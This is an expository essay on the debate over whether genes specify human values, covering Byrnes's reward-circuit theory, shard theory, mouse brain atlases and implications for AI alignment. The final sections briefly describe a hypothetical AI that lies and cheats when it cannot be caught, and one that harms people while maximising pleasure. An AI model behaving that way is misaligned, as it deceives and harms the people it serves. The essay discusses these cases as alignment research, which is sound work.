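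Byrnes thought part of the trouble was the word "values". Turner and Pope use it for what Byrnes would call desires, and he said he had complained about this repeatedly. The name "shard" itself comes from the phrase "shard of desire" in an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Turner's usage is broad. He once said he had something like a value against taking COVID tests, because a positive result had left him isolated and unhappy. He admitted that the breadth of the definition was a real drawback.

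Byrnes's example was a list of things he likes: Ghirardelli chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour Dani, and 5,000 more. No one thinks there is a gene for each, but genes that affect taste probably contribute to his liking for chocolate, and genes that affect his sense of beauty probably contribute to his liking for the river. Experience matters too, and he would probably like the river a bit more if his first kiss had been there.

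The claim that genes do not specify values is almost trivial if "values" means the individual items on such a list. Applied to the broad tastes behind the list, the claim is much stronger, and Byrnes would reject it. Miller's studies mostly measure something closer to those tastes.

Byrnes also thinks the reward circuitry is complex rather than crude, though much less complex than the desires it helps to produce. He guessed that describing the inborn circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), whereas describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. In support, he noted that people have about 25,000 genes but about 100 trillion connections between neurons.

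These are order-of-magnitude guesses, and comparing genes with connections supports only their direction. Pope made a similar argument to Miller, that the genome has only about 3 billion base pairs, so most of the brain's information must come from learning. Someone (Turner, to judge by Miller's answer) objected that a short program can produce far more data than it contains. For example, a few lines of code can print a billion digits of pi. The size of the genome therefore limits how much unpredictable detail genes can specify, but not how large or elaborate a structure they can build. Miller agreed that genes do not specify every connection and said that nobody claimed they did.

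Thousands of lines would leave room for many separate drives. Turner had called the inborn machinery simple only in comparison with a detector for something like high status, so his "simple" and Byrnes's "intricate" may describe much the same circuits. Miller gave a separate reason to expect the circuits to be robust, suggesting that if experience could easily rewire what people fundamentally want, others would take advantage of it.

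### Numbered neurons and the fear of death

Miller objected that the inaccessibility argument proves too much. Turner and Pope had written that genes cannot scan a brain to find the concept of death. Miller answered that genes never need to scan anything. They build a body, and natural selection keeps the versions that work. If genes needed access to a finished design before they could produce it, they could not produce spines or hearts either.

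A commenter thought Miller had answered a claim about development as if it were a claim about evolution. Babies are born with a blink reflex, so genes evidently contain a recipe for that circuit, but babies are not born fearing death or wanting dollar bills, and any recipe for those must involve a great deal of interaction with the world. Evolution can favour people who avoid death, but that does not explain what it changes in the brain. Pope compared the argument to the use of chemistry in biology, where facts about molecules limit how a cell could work without casting doubt on whether it works.

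Byrnes made the point more concrete with a hypothetical case in which the concept of death always involved neurons 89,642 and 976,387 in the temporal lobe, and genes wired those two to the fear circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He called this implausible. Most people may well store the concept in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even within a millimetre of the same spot, but a cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons. People also have different ideas of death, and small children have none.

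Byrnes also said he doubted that people have an inborn fear of death, but he did not think the argument ruled one out. He thought genes could still dispose people to fear death in particular by some indirect route, presumably one that involved learning. Turner's argument also allows this, since it rules out only direct specification. The two disagree about how likely it is that evolution used such routes.

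Miller called the argument a failure of imagination. He said that jumping spiders have extra eyes facing backwards to spot predators, and that this amounts to a fear of death built into the body. Turner did not dispute the spider example, since those eyes respond to things that a sense organ can detect. He replied with a hypothetical example in which adult frogs learn that a certain undercurrent is deadly, but nothing they can see or feel gives it away. Evolution might be unable to make frogs avoid it, he argued, and biologists would never notice the gap because they would be focused on the dangers that frogs do avoid.

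The frog example is a good answer to Miller's claim that animals track whatever matters to their survival, since their successes are easier to see than their failures. It also makes Turner's position harder to test. If the world would look much the same whether or not genes could access abstract concepts, the ordinary behaviour of animals is weak evidence for either side.

### Why genetic influence can grow with age

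Byrnes found the rise in heritability unsurprising. People with similar inborn rewards should tend to drift into similar ways of living, because they find the same things satisfying, but the drift takes time. His example is Alice, whose reward circuitry disposes her to sympathise with authoritarian ideas. She has a sheltered childhood and never hears an argument for them, so she is not an authoritarian child. By adulthood she has met more people, read more and lived in several places, so she has probably come across such arguments and found them appealing.

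A toy calculation shows how this can raise heritability even though the genes stay the same. Let a person's authoritarian leaning be

*L* = *nr* + *u*

where *r* is how rewarding they find authoritarian arguments, *n* is how many times they have met them, and *u* is the contribution of their upbringing. Suppose that *r* differs between people for purely genetic reasons, with a variance of 1, that *u* varies independently of it with a variance of 9, and that everyone of the same age has the same *n*. Heritability is then *n*² ÷ (*n*² + 9). After one encounter it is 0.1, after three it is 0.5 and after six it is 0.8.

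Pope offered a parallel from machine learning, where the reward function has no influence on an untrained agent's random behavior but gains influence as training goes on. Pope and Byrnes also rejected Miller's assumption that the reward system stops changing at birth. Byrnes gave the example of sex drive, which increases at puberty through development rather than learning. In July, in the comments on *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Pope had likewise attributed sexual desires that appear later in life mostly to changes in reward circuitry.

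This removes the contradiction that Miller saw, but it doesn't show that Byrnes is right. A dedicated circuit for political loyalty that matured at twenty would also make heritability rise. Byrnes also admitted that he did not know what kind of reward function could make someone sympathetic to authoritarianism, and called this an important open question. The slight fall in the heritability of personality suggests that the drift he describes is not strong enough to dominate every trait.

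The brain imaging results are no more decisive. Turner and Pope had written that the cortex starts out "locally" random, and Byrnes thought Miller had overlooked that word. In Byrnes's account, genes determine the large-scale wiring, which inclines each region to learn a certain sort of pattern. Similarly, the designers of an image-recognition network decide which layers connect before training, but the connection strengths start out random and the network has to learn everything it will know about images. Byrnes would therefore expect genes to influence large-scale wiring. A study would count against his account only if it found inherited detail in what particular circuits represent.

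### What Turner and Pope conceded

Another commenter told Miller that shard theory was mostly a catchier name for Byrnes's account of drives, with some additional claims about AI. Turner said the theory inherited an enormous amount from Byrnes's picture of the brain and from many private conversations with him that spring. He said he knew of no neuroscience on which they disagreed, and that Byrnes knew far more of it than he did. He named shard theory's own contributions as its emphasis on how shards compete and bargain, its account of where biases come from, and the attempt to apply it to AI systems in general. Byrnes was careful to say that he did not speak for shard theory.

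Pope made his most important concession when explaining how genes can influence values long after birth. He cited Byrnes's thought assessors and wrote that these learned predictors let the genome have "pointers" to certain parts of the learned world model. This is hard to reconcile with Turner's title, which describes human values as inaccessible to the genome, or with his estimate, less than two months earlier, of a 3% chance that genes access several interesting mental events. Pope's and Turner's statements are compatible only if a link that the brain has to learn does not count as access. Whether or not it counts, how much of human motivation depends on such links is a factual question. Byrnes's explanation of social instincts relies on them, whereas in shard theory a friendship-shard can form without them, from reward for a smile.

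Turner told Miller that they seemed to agree on most points, but Miller also objected more generally to the word "learned". Following Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, he argued that genes rely on regular features of the world to help build the brain, just as growing lungs rely on oxygen, and nobody says that lungs learn their shape from the air. He worried that once people call a trait such as jealousy "learned", they stop asking what it evolved to do. Byrnes's example of a songbird that learns a song most people would call innate suggests that calling a trait learned need not stop people from asking this.

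| | Point | Byrnes | Turner and Pope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Genetic differences help to explain differences in values | Finds twin studies compelling | Pope guesses about half the variance |
| Agreed | Genes cannot wire fear to preselected "death" neurons | Implausible, though an indirect route is possible | Very unlikely by any direct route |
| Disputed in wording | What people learn to care about | "Desires" | "Values" |
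| Disputed in wording | Inborn reward circuitry | Intricate, but far smaller than adult desires | "Crude", or simple compared with a status detector |
| Disputed in substance | How much motivation depends on learned links from concepts to inborn circuits | A great deal, including most social instincts | Pope accepts some such links; Turner doubts that genes reach many abstract concepts |

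## 2024 to 2026: new proposals, brain evidence and the lessons drawn for AI

Byrnes explained most social instincts through learned links between concepts and inborn circuits, but in 2022 he had only sketched how the brain might form these links. He gave a fuller account in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* in November 2024 and posted a third version of it as a preprint in May 2026. By then, two neuroscientists had used his division of the brain to interpret new data on brain cells, and Turner had become much less sure that genes cannot reach abstract concepts.

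### Reading other people's feelings

In the 2022 sketch, the Steering Subsystem had no way to detect whose pain a cringe signal was about, and ordinary learning should have erased the response. Byrnes now thinks that inborn control over attention solves both problems.

He starts with a simpler case, in which someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs across the edge of their view and a brainstem detector triggers alarm. If thought assessors learned from whatever was in mind at that moment, they would come to predict alarm at the thought of Taylor Swift. Byrnes suggests that the detector also pulls attention to the spider, and that the assessors learn only while attention is on what the eyes are seeing. They therefore link the alarm to the learned concept of a spider. Genes thus ensure that this concept is active during the learning without having located it.

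Byrnes proposes that people have inborn detectors of faces, voices and ways of walking. These switch on a signal he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" (member of the same species) flag, and thought assessors learn to switch it on even when the other person is absent. The flag briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily sensations, which normally constrain the part of the world model that represents feelings. Without that constraint, this part settles on whatever feeling best fits the rest of the current thought, which is about the other person.

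Byrnes gives the example of an employee whose boss, Zoe, is a tyrant. One of the employee's assessors works from what the employee sees, and learns that Zoe's arrival means stress. Another works from the feelings represented in the employee's world model. It learns only while the employee is attending to their own body, so all it learns is that the feeling of stress goes with actual stress. When the flag comes on, the feelings represented are Zoe's, so this assessor's output depends on whether Zoe seems stressed. The flag signals to the Steering Subsystem that the output concerns somebody else. The assessor isn't learning while the flag is on, so it keeps the link between the feeling of stress and actual stress.

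On Byrnes's account, people stop attending to their own body for a fraction of a second whenever they see a face. He says they don't notice because people are bad at noticing such brief shifts of attention. That is plausible, but it also means that introspection can't confirm the mechanism.

### From compassion to a craving for approval

Byrnes then builds what he calls a compassion/spite circuit. It needs two more signals in the Steering Subsystem. One places the other person on a scale from friend to enemy, and the other is a quick rise in arousal that reflects how much is at stake in dealing with them. In its simplest form, the circuit computes:

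reward = arousal × friendliness × apparent pleasure

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a boss and a neighbour both have a friendliness of 0.5, but the boss produces an arousal of 2 and the neighbour 0.5. If each seems pleased, with an apparent pleasure of 1, the boss's pleasure gives a reward of 1 and the neighbour's gives 0.25. For an enemy with a friendliness of −0.5, an arousal of 2 and an apparent pleasure of −1, the reward is also 1, which is schadenfreude.

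Byrnes thinks the circuit produces a desire to be liked, even though nothing in it refers to being liked. Eye contact, a face turning towards you and a voice saying "hey" all strongly set off the inborn detectors. At those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about you. The circuit is therefore most active when the other person's pleasure or displeasure is likely to be about you, so you learn to want people to feel good about you in particular.

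This changed Byrnes's view of whose admiration people crave, from those they admire to those who feel important to deal with. His nine-year-old son, for example, works tirelessly to impress his parents but barely cared when a four-year-old idolised him. Byrnes used the same idea to answer a commenter who asked why friends don't just sit around admiring each other. He replied that if Zoe will admire someone whatever they do, dealing with her begins to feel less important, so the arousal and the reward fade.

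The account also leads to a prediction, which Byrnes had not checked and does not consider strong. People with weak arousal responses, such as thrill-seekers, should care more about status relative to compassion. They would react to something as powerful as eye contact but hardly at all to a stranger glimpsed across the street, so most of their social rewards would come when somebody was thinking about them.

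Byrnes is least sure of the last steps. He calls his confidence rock-solid for the two subsystems, for the inborn detectors and for the thought assessors. He feels "pretty good" about the role of attention, but regards the particular circuits as speculative and at best oversimplified. He doesn't know which neurons separate friends from enemies. To find the flag, he suggests identifying the brainstem's face detector and then testing, one by one, the cell groups it connects to.

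### Why status is too abstract

This theory explains why people seek status, but Byrnes denies that status itself could be an inborn goal. In 2026 he wrote that status is too abstract and that no realistic genetic mechanism could be so specific. He therefore agrees with Turner about one item on Turner's list, the detector for someone of higher status.

Byrnes used a similar argument against a theory about laughter. Robin Hanson and Kevin Simler had suggested that people's ignorance of why they laugh needs a special explanation. Byrnes replied that even if evolution had favoured this ignorance, genes could not have produced it. He compared the task to editing an image classifier's training code so that the finished network is confused specifically about the shape of Toyota Camry tyres. He says no such edit exists if the programmer has no control over the training data. Turner makes the same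 point with his tree example.

Byrnes attributes the desire for status to the approval mechanism, which he says also leads people to follow norms and want credit. He points out that people sometimes stand up for a principle even when they expect everyone to scorn them, which is hard to explain if status is the real goal.

Byrnes's arousal signal still partly does what a status detector would do. He thinks people innately react to tall people, who might be able to beat them up, and learn who else has the power to affect their lives. A boss and a celebrity would both produce high arousal without any circuit that represents rank. Turner could accept all of this, since the innate reaction is to height, which is visible.

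The theory is less able to explain reactions to cheating, the case on which Turner had pressed his critics hardest. Byrnes says that social instincts can respond directly only to what another person seems to feel, because the Steering Subsystem has signals for pain or goosebumps but none for the contents of a thought. It cannot use the information that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, for example. Cheating is a matter of actions and intentions, and a cheat may feel cheerful, so Byrnes would need a further step to explain why people care so much about punishing cheats.

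### The variety of cells below the cortex

Atlases of the mouse brain also bear on whether the inborn circuitry is "crude", the word Byrnes had disliked. In 2023 several teams published atlases of the whole mouse brain that sort neurons by the genes they use. One drew on more than eight million cells and distinguished about 5,300 clusters. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that the greatest variety is in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum. Within each of the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, different parts mostly repeat the same types with modest variations. Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to have the greatest variety, and one had thought it might contain as many as 1,000 types.

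Chen and Macosko explain this with Byrnes's two subsystems. A learning system can grow by copying a standard unit, as engineers do when they add more of the same layers to an artificial network, whereas a system of inborn rules needs different parts for different jobs. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in order, and the circuit must also account for breathing and for what is in the mouth and stomach.

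They describe the pattern with a power law:

number of cell types = *c* × *N*ᵏ

Here *N* is the number of neurons, *c* is a constant and *k* determines how quickly the number of types grows with *N*. They find that *k* is below 1 in the Learning Subsystem and above 1 in the Steering Subsystem. To illustrate with invented values, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many types if *k* were 0.2, and about 16 times as many if *k* were 1.2.

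This is good evidence that genes put a lot of specific design into the regions Byrnes assigns to steering. It also makes "crude" a poor description of them, though Turner could still be right that the inborn machinery is simple compared with a detector for high status. It is much weaker evidence about values, because most of the variety could serve swallowing, breathing and temperature control. Chen and Macosko write that compassion, social bonding and curiosity are also inborn drives of the Steering Subsystem, but a count of cell types cannot establish that. Similarity between cells also doesn't rule out inborn content in the cortex, because the same types of cell can be wired together in different ways.

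The paper is not an independent test of Byrnes's theory either, because Chen and Macosko credit him with the idea of the subsystems and thank him for help with the writing. The atlases also describe mice. Columbia University's *Researchers at Columbia’s Naomi Berrie Diabetes Center Illuminate the Complexity* reports that a comparison of the human and mouse hypothalamus confirmed that many cell types are shared, but that related cells regulated their genes differently. Progress Educational Trust's *Cell atlas of the human hypothalamus published* describes an atlas based on 18 people, mostly men, that also showed key differences from mice.

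Stimulation experiments bear more directly on motivation. Chen and Macosko cite studies in which activating specific groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch, nausea or a state like that of social isolation. In a few human patients, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has brought on despair, shame or extreme generosity. So stimulating these regions can produce feelings that people usually have about other people. But the patients were adults who had already learned what to be ashamed of. Stimulation also activates the circuit directly, so these experiments don't show how a thought about a situation comes to activate it, which is the step Turner and Byrnes disagree about.

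Experiments on helping in rats have a similar limitation. Márquez and colleagues found in 2015 that rats in a T-shaped maze would choose the arm that helped another rat. Bartal and colleagues found in 2014 that rats would free a trapped rat, but only one they were on friendly terms with. A circuit with a friend-or-enemy signal would produce the second result. Byrnes offers a simpler explanation, that rats may squeak in a certain way when they are happy and find the sound rewarding. The inborn circuit would then need only a sound, which Turner has always allowed.

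### What each man infers for AI

Turner and Pope cared so much about how genes shape values because the answer could help designers align AI. Turner wrote that it would be enormous news for alignment if genes could locate concepts by a method designers could copy, or if genes could shape values without locating concepts at all. He expected the latter. If genes cannot locate the concept of family and people still love their families, designers may be able to give an AI good values without finding the right concepts inside it. In the comments on *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Pope said he expected genes to have "indirect handles" on the values people form, and thought designers could use similar methods on an AI.

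Their best argument is that this has already worked in humans. Billions of brains have learned world models that no one could inspect, and most people care about others. One reader went too far in concluding that alignment would look "ridiculously easy and obvious in hindsight". Evolution could discard its failures over an enormous number of attempts, and Turner acknowledged that the designers of a powerful AI will get very few, although, unlike evolution, they can plan ahead.

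In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes also reasons from the human case, arguing that if people can bring about a good future, then a sufficiently human-like AI probably can too. He is writing about a hypothetical AI that learns as the brain does and whose programmers can choose any reward function. He calls that choice "by far our most important intervention point". The same learning algorithm could work with almost any reward, and he traces human kindness to a few particular ones. He expects an AI without similar rewards to lie and cheat whenever that is to its advantage, with no concern for human welfare.

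This is a strong reply to Turner's optimism. Human beings are evidence that at least one set of inborn rewards can lead to decent values, but not that most sets would. Byrnes estimated in the comments on *The heritability of human values* that the human reward circuitry may be small compared with adult desires, but it still has to reward the right things.

Turner and Pope reply that if values depend on surroundings as well as reward, as shard theory holds, designers can also shape an AI's values through its training environment and may not have to reproduce the human drives. Byrnes agrees that surroundings matter but finds this more worrying, because human drives have always operated in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed, and could have different effects in an AI.

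Byrnes would not copy all of these rewards anyway. He would leave out those for seeing enemies suffer and for picking fights, and keep sympathy and approval. Sympathy alone might produce an AI that maximises pleasure by strapping everyone to a table with a heroin drip. Approval should counteract this, since in people it leads to pride in being honest and to respect for what others want. But Byrnes notices that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, and a far more powerful AI might know that nobody could catch it. He argues both sides of this in a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist observes that people can care what a cartoon character would think of them, even though it can never catch them out.

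*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions whether an AI's motives need to be human, arguing that its principles only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it meets. The essay concedes that this leaves some standard worries unanswered, such as an AI that finds a harmful plan its principles happen to permit. Chen and Macosko lean towards Byrnes. They suggest that alignment is hard partly because engineers train a powerful learner first and then add a reward based on human judgements, whereas animals have many opposing drives from the start. Yet their examples show that an elaborate reward system can fail too. Refined sugar exploits an inborn taste for calories, and caribou still migrate according to day length although climate change has changed when the plants they eat grow.

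### Finding concepts after training

Turner opened his 2022 post by saying that it seems hard to scan a trained network and locate its concept of a tree. But by 2026, interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, could often find such a concept by comparing a trained network's activity on examples with and without trees.

His main analogy still holds, because it concerns a rule that someone must write before training. The researchers already know what a tree is, and they can inspect the finished network, test a candidate and try again, while genes can do none of this. Turner's conclusion that genes cannot address most concepts could still be true even if AI designers have found a method that evolution never did.

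The new methods weaken one of his premises. If a search procedure fixed in advance can find the same concept in many separately trained networks, then the 2022 commenter's proposal for finding concepts by example is sound in principle. Such a procedure would still have to fit in a genome, run on neurons and have examples of something like death. The commenter also doubted that these searches would keep working on much more capable AI. People treat a coin toss as random, but a mind that could calculate the air currents and the spin might have no use for the concept of chance.

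In October 2024, Turner added a note to his post raising his estimate of the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events from 3% to 30%. He changed it because of gradient routing, a technique in which designers decide before training which part of a network each kind of data may change, and so control where the network stores what it learns from that data. This is a closer parallel than interpretability to what genes would have to do. Turner said it was unclear whether genes direct learning to particular areas of the cortex in this way, but that it seemed possible.

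A tenfold increase is a large concession about confidence, but gradient routing controls location only coarsely. Byrnes explains in a footnote why coarse control would not be enough for social instincts. Genes may well determine which area of the cortex handles sounds and which handles sights. But hearing that Xiu thinks you're cute feels very different from hearing that Fang does, and the brain builds both thoughts from the same kinds of material, so an inborn circuit could not distinguish them by area alone.
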